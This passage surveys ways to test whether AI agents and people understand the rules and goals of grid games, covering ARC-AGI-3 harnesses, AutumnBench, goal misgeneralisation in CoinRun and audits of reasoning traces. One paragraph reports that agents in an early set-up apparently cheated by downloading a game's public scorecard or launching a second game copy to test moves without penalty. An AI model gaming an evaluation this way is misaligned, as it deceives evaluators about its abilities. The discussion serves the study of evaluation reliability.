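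Prose is useful at this stage because it can record doubt. A goal function has to return true or false, so it can't express "reach grey, perhaps only after removing yellow". In a comparison on the first three levels of one game, with five runs of each version, OPINE-World needed fewer moves and fewer code rewrites when it could keep its prose notes.

OPINE-World also has a way of noticing that a rule is missing a condition. It counts what happens to each type of object after each action. Suppose the right arrow has moved the square six times and failed to move it four times. In a game without chance, such mixed results mean that the program has overlooked something. The system then looks for a feature that separates the two groups, such as a wall on the right, and scores what remains unclear in each group:

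- uncertainty = 1 − (count of the most common result) ÷ (number of observations + 1)

For all ten presses together, the formula gives 1 − 6/11, or about 0.45. If the presses are split, it gives 1 − 6/7 (0.14) for those where the way is open and 1 − 4/5 (0.20) for those where there is a wall. Both values fall towards zero as consistent observations accumulate, and the system can spend its moves on something else. Without this guidance, its score fell from 78.4 to 58.2, and it finished 12 games instead of 20.

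*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a simpler system that other researchers call EWM. A coding agent writes the program and is prompted to check it against past observations and to simplify it repeatedly. EWM has no rule about when to settle on a goal. One of its checks tests whether the planner can reach the end of each solved level inside the program, but this covers only wins that have already happened. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong theory too early and then keeps refining it, and suggests having it track competing hypotheses.

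Settling on a goal early should save moves. On the 13 games that all three systems finished, Twin used 3,357 moves, OPINE-World 5,367 and EWM 5,381. On the 25 first levels, where early goal-setting should matter most, Twin used 444 moves and OPINE-World 744. But the systems run on different models (GPT-5.6 Sol for Twin, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for OPINE-World and GPT-5.5 for EWM), so timing may explain only part of the difference.

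Scores also vary a lot between runs. In Rodionov's tests, EWM scored 100 on ft09 with GPT-5.4 and only 57.8 with the generally stronger GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, it averaged 58.1 over all 25 games, while the later run that Skoutnev and colleagues use for comparison scored 63.8. A tester should collect programs from several runs before concluding that a system can or can't describe a game.

### Games that suit the method

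Exact replay works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a game with dice, a perfect description would fail the replay check whenever the dice came up differently. OPINE-World would also search for a hidden condition to explain results that were due to chance. The player built by Colas and colleagues can handle such games because it runs each candidate program 20 times and checks how often the observed event occurs.

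Twin's program also takes only the current grid as input. It can handle a hidden map, as in bp35, because the map stays the same and the program can store it. It can't represent a variable that never appears on the screen, and Skoutnev and colleagues consider such games beyond its scope. OPINE-World can use the history of play to reconstruct some hidden variables. For a game with smooth movement instead of cells, a tester would have to choose how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

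The tester also needs a copy of the game that lets them return to a chosen state and try a different move. With only a recording, they can check only how well the program fits the play that was recorded.

Asking for code also creates opportunities to cheat. Rodionov audited runs from an early version of his set-up, in which the agent had internet access. One agent appears to have downloaded a public scorecard for the game it was playing, and another appears to have started a second copy of a game, which would let it try out moves without penalty. He then hid the games' names, blocked the web and prevented second copies. Without such measures, a correct program might contain rules that the system looked up.

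### How much credit belongs to the model

Twin's 32-point lead over the ordinary coding harness can't all be due to writing a description in code. The comparison removed five things at once: the program, the replay check, the planner, the goal search and the rule to stop at a mismatch. It therefore doesn't show how much each contributed.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, Rodionov (2026) separates some of these parts by comparing four versions of a coding agent. The first kept its theory of the game in prose. The second also had to maintain a program, the third was also prompted to simplify that program, and the fourth added a fixed format and replay checks. All four could use Python for scratch work.

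The version with replay checks scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though sometimes only narrowly. Requiring a program without those checks did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the prose version scored higher at both effort levels. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the prose version completed every public level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. Rodionov ran each combination once per game and used only the public games, so small differences between versions may be noise. Still, the GPT-5.6 Sol result shows that a strong model can play these games very well without keeping a program of the rules.

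A program is therefore more useful for testing a description than for showing how the system plays. It also mixes the work of the model and the harness. When Twin had no goal, the harness picked a promising state and the model described it in code, so a correct description would be partly the harness's work. A tester who wants to know what the model understood by itself can save the model's first goal hypothesis before the harness suggests candidates, and mark later versions separately.

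## Checking the description against what the system does

A tester can use a system's description of a game to predict how it will play, then watch whether it plays that way. A system that gives the toy game's goal as "reach grey" should walk straight to grey in level 2, while one that has worked out what the yellow tile does should go to that tile first. Some researchers test a player's understanding through tasks alone, without asking the player to explain anything.

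### WorldTest: explore first, then face a task

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a test of this kind, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. It is meant to work for any player, including people, language models and agents that produce no language.

In the first phase, the player explores a game with no score, reward or goal. It can restart the game at any time, which lets it repeat an experiment with one thing changed. When the player decides it is ready, the tester starts the second phase by giving it an explicit task, usually in an altered version of the game. The score depends only on what the player does in this second phase. Before exploring, the player learns what type of task to expect, for instance that a rule will change, but not which rule.

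Each task stands in for a question about how the game works in general, which Warrier and colleagues call an *environment-level query*. An example from the toy game is "Can the blue square in level 1 ever stand on grey while yellow is still on the board?" The record of a win doesn't contain the answer, so the player has to work it out from the position of the walls. By contrast, "Where was the blue square after three moves?" is about a single run, and the player can look up the answer in the record of that run.

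In plain notation, the query and the task that stands in for it are:

- query(game) → answer
- task(game, details) → changed game, objective, number of steps

The details might be which cells to hide or which rule to change. A player should be able to do well at the task only if it could have answered the query.

### AutumnBench's three tasks

AutumnBench applies WorldTest to 43 small grid games, with three tasks per game, or 129 in total. Most grids are 16×16 cells. Some games resemble Atari or board games, while others imitate processes such as plant growth or building sandcastles. Seventeen of the 43 games involve chance. The player can press an arrow key, click a cell or wait a turn.

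- *Filling in a hidden part.* The player steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid towards the end. It then chooses from six options what is under the mask in the last frame. In level 1 of the toy game, a tester could cover yellow's cell and end the recording after the blue square has passed through. A player who knows that the tile disappears would choose the empty cell.
- *Noticing a changed rule.* One rule changes partway through play, and the player has to identify the first frame that shows the change. If touching yellow no longer removed it, the first sign in level 1 would come on the fifth move, when the blue square steps off and the tile is still there.
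- *Planning to a target.* The player sees how part of the grid should look at the end and has to get it into that state without starting over. In level 2, the target might be an empty cell where yellow was and the blue square back in the top left corner, which takes four moves down and four up.

The hidden-part and planning tasks are pass or fail. In the changed-rule task, the player gets full marks for the right frame or the one before it, nothing for any earlier frame, and partial marks for a later one.

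### The scores

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They gave five models, and later Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt per problem. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Hidden part | Changed rule | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
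| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |

(The published overall scores for Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B differ slightly from the averages of their three tasks.)

People scored 90.2% overall and beat the five original models on every type of task. Opus 4.6 is older than the models in several of the ARC-AGI-3 studies described above, so the gap may be smaller for current systems.

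Warrier and colleagues' method of scoring people also widens the gap. Online participants vary a lot in effort, so the researchers took the 80th-percentile score on each problem, which is roughly the fifth-best of 20 attempts. A player with a one-in-four chance of solving each pass-or-fail problem would score 25% on single attempts, which is how the models were judged, but about 60% by the method used for people.

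Random play provides a baseline for the model scores. On the hidden-part task, a random guess is right one time in six, and a guesser would match the two Gemini models' 11 correct answers out of 43 roughly one time in ten. On the planning task, a program that pressed keys and clicked at random reached the target within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the five original models. The comparison isn't exact, because a model that stops much sooner has fewer chances to reach the target by luck. Still, a planning score of 35% is weak evidence that a model understands the game.

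The changed-rule task has a similar problem. Even an extremely late answer earns about 0.2 under the published formula. The random program triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average. If it had then always chosen the last frame, it would have scored at least 16%. Three of the six models scored less than that.

A tester also needs to know how well a player with perfect knowledge would do. Warrier and colleagues built a program that had the actual code of every game, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three types of task. For example, it looked for changed rules by acting at random, and it planned only ten moves ahead. Knowing the rules did not guarantee a high score, as was also the case when models received cards stating them.

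### Why the models fell short

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how the models experimented. Resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's actions, but less than 7% combined for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 games. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would when changing one thing at a time. On a scale where 1 means the actions before and after the reset were the same, people averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.

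The researchers also found that models often kept their rules after seeing evidence against them. In one game, a single blue cell moves even when the player does nothing. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed keys, watched the cell move, and concluded that the left key moves it right, the other three keys move it left, and it only moves horizontally. Its notes from this phase don't mention waiting a turn, which would have shown that the cell moves without any key. In the test recording, the cell moved down on the first turn, when nobody had pressed anything. The model noticed the difference and suggested gravity, then some kind of oscillation, but it never revisited its rules about the keys in the notes.

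Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation. The models triggered between 69% and 83% of the rules in the games' code while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people, so they had seen most of the rules at work. Each model tended to score higher in games where it had triggered more rules, but the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40). Warrier and colleagues point out that an association between resets and scores doesn't show that resets cause better learning. An experiment could test this by requiring models to use resets.

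### The case against answers in words

Warrier and colleagues used tasks instead of questions because, they argue, answers in ordinary language are informal and impractical to mark automatically. Programs and logical formulas are easier to mark, but requiring them makes it hard to compare different kinds of player fairly. Someone who has mastered a game may not be able to write it in Python, and an agent trained with PPO can't write anything.

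In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a language model applying a rubric agreed with human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with each other, which weakens the objection about marking. The objection about fairness is harder to answer. It applies to prose as well as programs, because some agents have no language.

But tasks also aren't the same for all players. In AutumnBench, people saw a coloured picture that updated three to eight times a second, while the models read lists of colour names and had unlimited time. The instructions also affected the results. In a smaller test on eight of the games, Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.26 with the original prompt and 0.06 with another version, though with so few problems, some of that difference may be due to chance.

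A more basic difficulty is that we can't tell from behaviour alone which of several theories produced it. A player who chooses the right frame may have worked out the rule, or may have ruled out the other five options because they looked odd. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this can happen with goals. Sometimes two goals always lead to the same behaviour, for instance because one doubles every reward in the other. In other cases, the goals would lead to different behaviour, but only in a situation the player has not yet faced.

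A tester can create that missing situation, using the system's description as a guide. If a system says the goal is to reach grey, the tester knows to look for a level where reaching grey isn't enough.

### Dynamics without a purpose

AutumnBench mainly tests whether a player understands a game's dynamics, because its exploration phase has no goal to discover. Even the planning task shows the player the target. A player could pass the toy-game versions of all three tasks without knowing that the grey tile has anything to do with winning.

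To test whether the player has worked out the purpose, the tester needs levels where rival goals require different moves. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such levels precisely by comparing the true goal with a rival:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every best way to pursue the rival goal is also a best way to pursue the true goal.
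- A level is *distinguishing* if at least one best way to pursue the rival goal falls short on the true goal.

With "reach grey" as the rival goal, level 1 of the toy game is non-distinguishing and level 2 is distinguishing.

The size of the shortfall is called *regret*:

- regret = best possible score on the level − the player's score

If a win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a player that goes to grey and stays there has a regret of 0 in level 1 and 1 in level 2. A tester who can generate layouts can simulate a player that pursues the rival goal, then pick the layouts where that player's regret is highest.

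Average scores can hide a wrong goal when few levels are distinguishing. If only one level in 100 is like level 2, a player that always heads for grey still wins 99% of the levels. A tester should therefore report results on distinguishing levels separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for training. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall the training process allows, an agent can count as nearly optimal while pursuing the rival goal on every level. They also found that agents learned the intended goal more reliably when a program chose training levels with high regret, although this didn't always work.

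### The moved coin in CoinRun

The best-known experiments with rival goals used agents that could not describe anything. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the left of the level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for collecting a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

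In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from an agent losing its skills. They say that skills correspond roughly to understanding a game's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better with moved coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

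Counting collected coins can be misleading, because an agent that runs right will hit some of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned the goal.

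With 50,000 levels, the difference of 3.63 points is too large to be chance. It still isn't good evidence that the agent was looking for the coin, because an agent that has learned to avoid monsters and lava will also get further and hit more coins. The agent's behaviour in individual levels was more informative. In one, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

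Armstrong and colleagues also report that their own method, ACE, raised the figure to 71.70%. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers would need to confirm the result. The method produces two candidate goals and shows a person an image typical of each, and the person picks the right one. This step could be useful for testing agents without language, because the images partly replace a goal hypothesis in words.

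### When the behaviour still fits two goals

The coin experiment left it unclear whether the agents in CoinRun had learned to move right or to reach the wall that the coin had always been next to. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

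This settled what the agent did, but its behaviour did not match its internal estimates of reward. Agents of this type contain a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come from each position. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and having the coin in view made no discernible difference. A researcher who described the agent's goal from the critic alone would have said "reach the wall" and predicted its moves wrongly.

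Training sometimes leaves the goal ambiguous. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Training never showed whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake. "Reach the yellow line" would describe the training levels perfectly but would not predict which object the agent chose.

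An agent can also mistake a step towards the goal for the goal itself. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A system asked about this game might correctly say that keys open chests and chests give points. To learn whether it acts on that description, a tester would need a level with spare keys.

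### Changing the goal of a game the player has learned

A tester can also keep the game the same and give the player a different goal. Ying and colleagues count the ability to pursue altered goals as part of generalising well within a newly learned domain. Lake, Ullman and colleagues suggested something similar in 2017 in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, using the Atari game *Frostbite*. Someone who has learned to play for a high score can also try for the lowest possible score, whereas a network trained only to raise its score has learned moves that suit that one goal.

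Playing for a low score requires some understanding of the original purpose, because the player has to know what earns points to avoid it. But a player that does nothing may also score nothing, so the new goal should require the player to act.

In level 2 of the toy game, for example, the tester could ask the player to touch both coloured tiles without ending the level, or to say if that can't be done. The request doesn't reveal which tile matters or whether the task is possible. The likely responses correspond to different theories:

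| What the player believes | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The level ends on grey once yellow has gone | Touch grey first and then yellow, which takes ten moves |
| The level ends on grey | Say that it can't be done |
| The way to play is yellow, then grey | Follow its usual route and end the level by accident |

The last player could win level 2 every time and would probably describe the goal well enough to get full marks. Changing the goal shows that it has learned a sequence of steps without understanding why the order matters.

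### Pairing a description with a test

A description and a test of behaviour are most useful together. To pair them, the tester:

1. saves the description and turns it into a definite prediction, asking the system to clarify anything vague
2. writes a rival description that also fits everything the system has seen
3. finds a layout where the two descriptions predict different moves or outcomes
4. writes down both predictions before running the test
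5. has a copy of the system play the layout, with its record of play but without the tester's questions
6. repeats the test on other layouts and compares the results with a player that acts at random

Suppose a system has cleared both levels of the toy game, going straight to yellow in level 2 and winning in nine moves. It describes the goal as "remove yellow, then reach grey". The rival description "touch both tiles, in either order" fits the same two wins, because the system has never touched grey first. A layout with a single row is enough to distinguish them:

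```
Y . . B . G
```

| Goal | Shortest plan | Total moves | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove yellow, then reach grey | Three left, then five right | 8 | Left |
| Touch both tiles, in either order | Two right, then five left | 7 | Right |

If the system acts on its description, it should go left. A player moving left or right at random would also go left half the time, so one layout proves little. With six layouts, a random player would have a 1 in 64 chance (1.6%) of making the predicted first move every time. Half the layouts should be mirror images, or a system that prefers going left would pass.

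The tester should tell the system to win in as few moves as possible. Otherwise, a move to the right might just be an experiment. The tester should also use a fresh copy of the system for each layout, because a copy that touches grey and then yellow will see that the level hasn't ended and may change its theory before the next attempt.

The same procedure works for a single mechanism, such as whether a yellow tile disappears or stays underneath the blue square. AutumnBench's hidden-part task can test this if the options include both an empty cell and a yellow tile. If the system wrote its description as a program, running it gives the prediction directly, as with Twin's untried moves.

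If the moves match the description, the tester can reject that rival but not others. For example, the six layouts would not rule out "touch every coloured tile, finishing on grey" unless one included a tile of a third colour. If the moves consistently match the rival, the system is not acting on the goal it stated, even if it stated the game's goal correctly.

Moves that match neither description are harder to interpret. The tester can give another copy of the system the correct goal and have it play the same layout. If that copy fails too, the layout is too difficult to test what the system understands. If it succeeds, the original copy was probably unsure of the goal or had a third theory of what it was.

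The original copy may also have had no consistent goal. Langosco and colleagues tried checking for this on a 20×20 grid. They compared how probable a player's moves would be if it were heading for some cell with how probable they would be if it were only reacting to what was in front of it. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a player heading for the wrong cell was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a player that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, but in one as small as the toy game, a tester could treat every cell as a possible goal and make the same comparison.

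## Reading a run's stated reasoning beside its moves

A description collected at the end of a run shows only what the system believed by then. To find out how it formed those beliefs, a tester can go through the whole run and compare each stated belief with the move that followed and the result. The tester can find these beliefs in the reasoning trace (the text a model produces while working out its next action), in any notes the system keeps, or in a think-aloud recording if the player is a person.

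The table is an audit of an invented run of the toy game. The system wins level 1 in eight moves. In level 2 it visits grey twice before it removes yellow, and it wins on move 17.

| Level, move | Belief stated before the move | Move | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | "The arrows probably move the blue square." | Right | The square moves one cell | Supported |
| 1, 4 | "Yellow may be a coin, and it's on my way." | Right, onto yellow | Yellow has gone when the square moves on | Removal supported, "coin" untested |
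| 1, 8 | "Reaching grey should finish the level." | Down, onto grey | The level ends | Open |
| 2, 5 | "Grey is the exit." | Down, onto grey | The level continues | Contradicted |
| 2, 7 | "Perhaps I have to enter grey from the left." | Right, onto grey | The level continues | Contradicted |
| 2, 12 | "Yellow had gone last time. I'll remove it first." | Left, onto yellow | The level continues | Open |
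| 2, 17 | "Now grey should work." | Up, onto grey | The level ends | Matches the key |

At the end, this system would probably describe the goal as "remove yellow, then reach grey" and earn full marks. The audit also shows that it won level 1 without knowing that yellow mattered, and that it reasoned badly in level 2. There it used two moves on the theory about entering grey from the left, which level 1 had already ruled out because the system had won by entering from above.

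The tester should use only what the system wrote before it saw the result. It also helps to note how sure the system was. In Karten's *Continual Harness*, an agent rates each entry in its memory from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). A tester can rate the same entries from the run's record and compare the two sets of ratings. But the false claim "reaching grey finishes the level" would earn a 4 ("confirmed once") after level 1, so a tester should also ask after each win which other goals would fit that win.

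### ARC Prize's audit of 160 runs

In spring 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation audited 160 runs of ARC-AGI-3 games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the team:

1. downloaded the moves and reasoning from every run of a public game
2. wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer
3. had a coding agent (Codex or Claude Code) compare the reasoning with the strategy and look for failures
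4. looked for patterns across games for each model, and then across the two models
5. checked the findings by hand

A written strategy used as an answer key explains how to win, unlike a list of mechanisms such as the one Liu and colleagues compiled. A system that knows every rule but plans badly will therefore also depart from the strategy.

In the most common of the three common failures ARC Prize found, a model identifies what an action does but doesn't turn it into a rule it can use. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown at the top left. Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotates the container and by step 6 that another pours paint. It never combined the two to copy the picture, and it scored 0%. ARC Prize describes this as a true local effect with a false world model. But a grader using an answer key would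 give the run credit for two mechanisms and none for the goal, so the model mainly lacked an understanding of the game's purpose.

Something similar happened in cn04, where the player fits shapes together. By step 23, Opus 4.7 had correctly worked out that it should rotate a shape and then place it. But it wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following nonexistent signs of progress in the top row.

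Models also fail by mistaking an unfamiliar game for one they know. The two models compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand or flooding an area with colour, and it treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as Breakout. ARC Prize argues that the models built a full theory of the game from a loose visual resemblance, then wasted moves testing it.

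The published quotation about Breakout is more tentative than that. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 wrote that ls20 "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle", and that the central object "might be the ball". Liu and colleagues would not count such a guess as an error, because they require a player to have accepted a false belief. The moves that followed may show that GPT-5.5 did accept it, but a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

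The remaining failure is winning a level without learning the game. The clearest case is ka59, where Opus 4.7 cleared level 1 on the false theory that a click teleports the character, then carried the theory into level 2 and got stuck. ARC Prize also puts ar25 under this heading, but in that run Opus 4.7 correctly saw by step 4 that objects move as mirror images, and it cleared level 1. In level 2, it discovered at step 227 that the player can move the mirror's axis, then drifted into invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. A tester should record these failures separately, since better experiments would help a model that never had the right rule, while better notes would help one that had it and lost it.

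ARC Prize also found that the two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it rarely committed to any. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The step numbers make individual cases easy to check, because anyone can open the replay at that move. The general claims are harder to assess because ARC Prize doesn't report how many runs showed each failure, even the most common one. The named examples come from five of the 25 public games.

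ARC Prize also doesn't report how often the coding agent and the human checkers agreed, or how many findings the checkers rejected. Checking findings by hand catches false alarms, but it misses any failure that the coding agent overlooked. The coding agents come from the same two companies as the models under audit, and ARC Prize doesn't say which agent read which model's runs.

The lack of an agreement figure matters because ARC Prize has published two conflicting accounts of Opus 4.7 in ar25. According to the audit, the model recognized the mirrored movement almost at once. A month later, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compared Opus 4.7 with its successor and reported that Opus 4.7 got through the same level by brute force in 136 actions and never stated the rule. The accounts may describe different runs, since the 160 runs include about three per model for each game.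 If they describe the same run, two readings of one trace disagree about whether the model knew the rule.

The models' descriptions are also hard to compare because they were collected under different conditions. Opus 4.7 played in the standard set-up. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard tests, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" intended to draw out more explicit descriptions of how it was interpreting the game. Its descriptions therefore come from different runs than its official score of 0.43%. The mode may also explain part of its apparent indecision, because a model that has to keep describing how it interprets a game may list more interpretations.

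The software around the models also affected what they could learn. OpenAI investigated the low scores after reading the audit and found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and the harness dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past level 1, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels.

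Lost memory could plausibly explain some of GPT-5.5's failures too. Under the original prompt, ARC Prize noticed, GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, so they had no notes to carry forward. ARC Prize changed the prompt in June but did not retest earlier models because of the cost. Lost memory explains the Opus 4.7 run in cd82 less well, because Anthropic's models did write out their thoughts, and steps 4 and 6 are too close together for the deletion of old moves to matter.

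There is also direct evidence that GPT-5.5 could do better with different software. It averaged 58.1 on the public games in EWM, Rodionov's program-writing harness. Those games are easier than the ones behind its official score of 0.43, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The audit is therefore best read as a description of two models in one set-up.

### Comparing people and AI systems that won

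ARC Prize mostly examined failed runs. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues studied successful ones, comparing think-aloud recordings of 144 games completed by 64 people with the public records of 119 games completed by AI systems. Those systems were OPINE-World, Schema and a third harness, VISTA, which stores what the model has seen so it can look it up later.

| Measure | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
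| Mechanisms recognised before they first operated | 4.0% | 7.3% to 11.3%, depending on the system |
| Runs with a loose description of a mechanism | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| False conclusions about mechanisms | 15 | 593 |
| Of these, corrected later | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Times a player said it didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation | 79 | 29 |
| Times the goal was undetermined | 57 | 83 |
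| Of these, with at least one candidate goal | 36 (63%) | 79 (95%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 | 822 |
| Of these, recovered from later | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |

(The figures for early recognition also include six AI runs that did not finish their game.)

The most striking difference is in false conclusions, with about five per run for the AI systems and one in every ten runs for people. Liu and colleagues partly attribute this difference to the AI systems' reasoning, code and notes, which make many explicit claims that a marker can check, whereas people talking as they play leave much unsaid. The difference therefore doesn't show that the AI systems misunderstood the games 50 times as often.

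The same goes for loose descriptions. The person who said that an enemy in TU93 follows the player's path, without saying how far behind, knew enough to plan a detour to lead it away. OPINE-World recorded the route of a patrolling enemy in the same game as five row numbers and worked out that a round trip takes eight moves. A tester who requires exact numbers would mark down half of these human winners for omitting details they may not have needed.

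The similar correction rates, 73% and 76%, are less informative than they look. With only 15 human cases, the true rate for people could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. Both rates are probably too high as well, because the comparison included only winning runs, and a player who holds on to a false theory is more likely to fail. Opus 4.7's run of ka59, for example, would have been excluded. ARC Prize's examples, by contrast, include no player that started with a wrong theory, corrected it and finished the game. To find out how often a wrong theory ruins a run, a tester would have to follow a fixed set of runs from the start and count both wins and failures.

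People and AI systems also gathered information differently. Of the actions taken at least partly to learn something, 40.6% of people's and 10.7% of the AI systems' explored an unfamiliar situation without a particular hypothesis. Tests of a stated hypothesis made up 49% in both groups. The beliefs column in an audit table for a human player would therefore often be empty, which shouldn't count against the player.

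After recognising all the main mechanisms introduced so far, people took another 95.1 actions on average to finish the level, and AI systems with harnesses took another 49.2. These averages cover only levels where the record shows that the player recognised every mechanism, which was true of 228 of the 1,057 levels people completed. Still, they suggest that people also show a delay between stating the rules and using them, like the one ARC Prize observed in models.

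### When better play leaves a thinner record

An audit depends on what the system writes down, and a system can play better while writing down less. Liu and colleagues examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning across requests and condenses long conversations. Testers cannot see the preserved reasoning.

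| GPT-6 Astra on the 25 public games | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Games completed | 12 | 25 |
| Observable mechanisms that the record shows it recognised | 77.5% | 41.2% |
| Recognised mechanisms that it later lost or distorted | 55 of 221 (25%) | 4 of 132 (3%) |

With the Adapter, Astra finished every game, yet an auditor could confirm that it recognised only 41.2% of the mechanisms. On just one of its 183 completed levels does the record show that it had recognised all the main mechanisms introduced by then. It would be absurd to conclude that Astra understood the games less well when it played them better. A missing statement is weak evidence of missing knowledge, and the two should have different marks in an audit. (Whether a statement that does appear reflects what drives the model is a separate question.)

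The last row gives the share of correct rules that a system recognised and then lost, as Opus 4.7 did in ar25. In the Standard harness, Astra lost a quarter of the rules it had recognised, while the Schema and OPINE-World systems lost only about 4% of theirs. Liu and colleagues warn that the differences between the records limit such comparisons, but the pattern fits OpenAI's complaint that a model forgets what it has worked out when the harness discards its reasoning.

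### When a familiar game helps and when it misleads

Players compared the game to one they already knew in about a quarter of the human wins and a fifth of the AI wins that Liu and colleagues studied, although ARC Prize treats such comparisons as a cause of failure. A Schema agent, for example, interpreted ft09 as the puzzle Lights Out, in which pressing a tile also changes its neighbours.

People sometimes choose the wrong comparison too. One person playing BP35 took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried to use it, and gave up the idea when it didn't work. This mistake is of the same kind as GPT-5.5's, which casts doubt on The Decoder's remark that a human familiar with Breakout would almost never make GPT-5.5's mistake.

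An audit therefore depends on what the player does after making the comparison. The tester can write down what the comparison predicts, such as "the ball will bounce off the paddle", and look for a move that tests it. If the prediction fails and the player keeps the theory, the comparison has done harm. If the player never tests the prediction, the tester can't tell whether the comparison did harm.

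Neither study shows whether comparisons help or hurt on average. Answering that would require knowing what percentage of a single system's wins included a comparison, and what percentage of its losses did. ARC Prize doesn't report a percentage for the losses it examined, and Liu and colleagues report one only for wins.

### Scores since the audit

Other models have since overtaken the two that ARC Prize audited. Both had official scores below 1% when ARC Prize published the audit on 1 May 2026, and the table shows how scores changed over the following months. The figures from September 28 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the model's Adapter result, so other high scores on the list may also come from harnesses of that kind.

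| Date in 2026 | Model | Official score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| May 1 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
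| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

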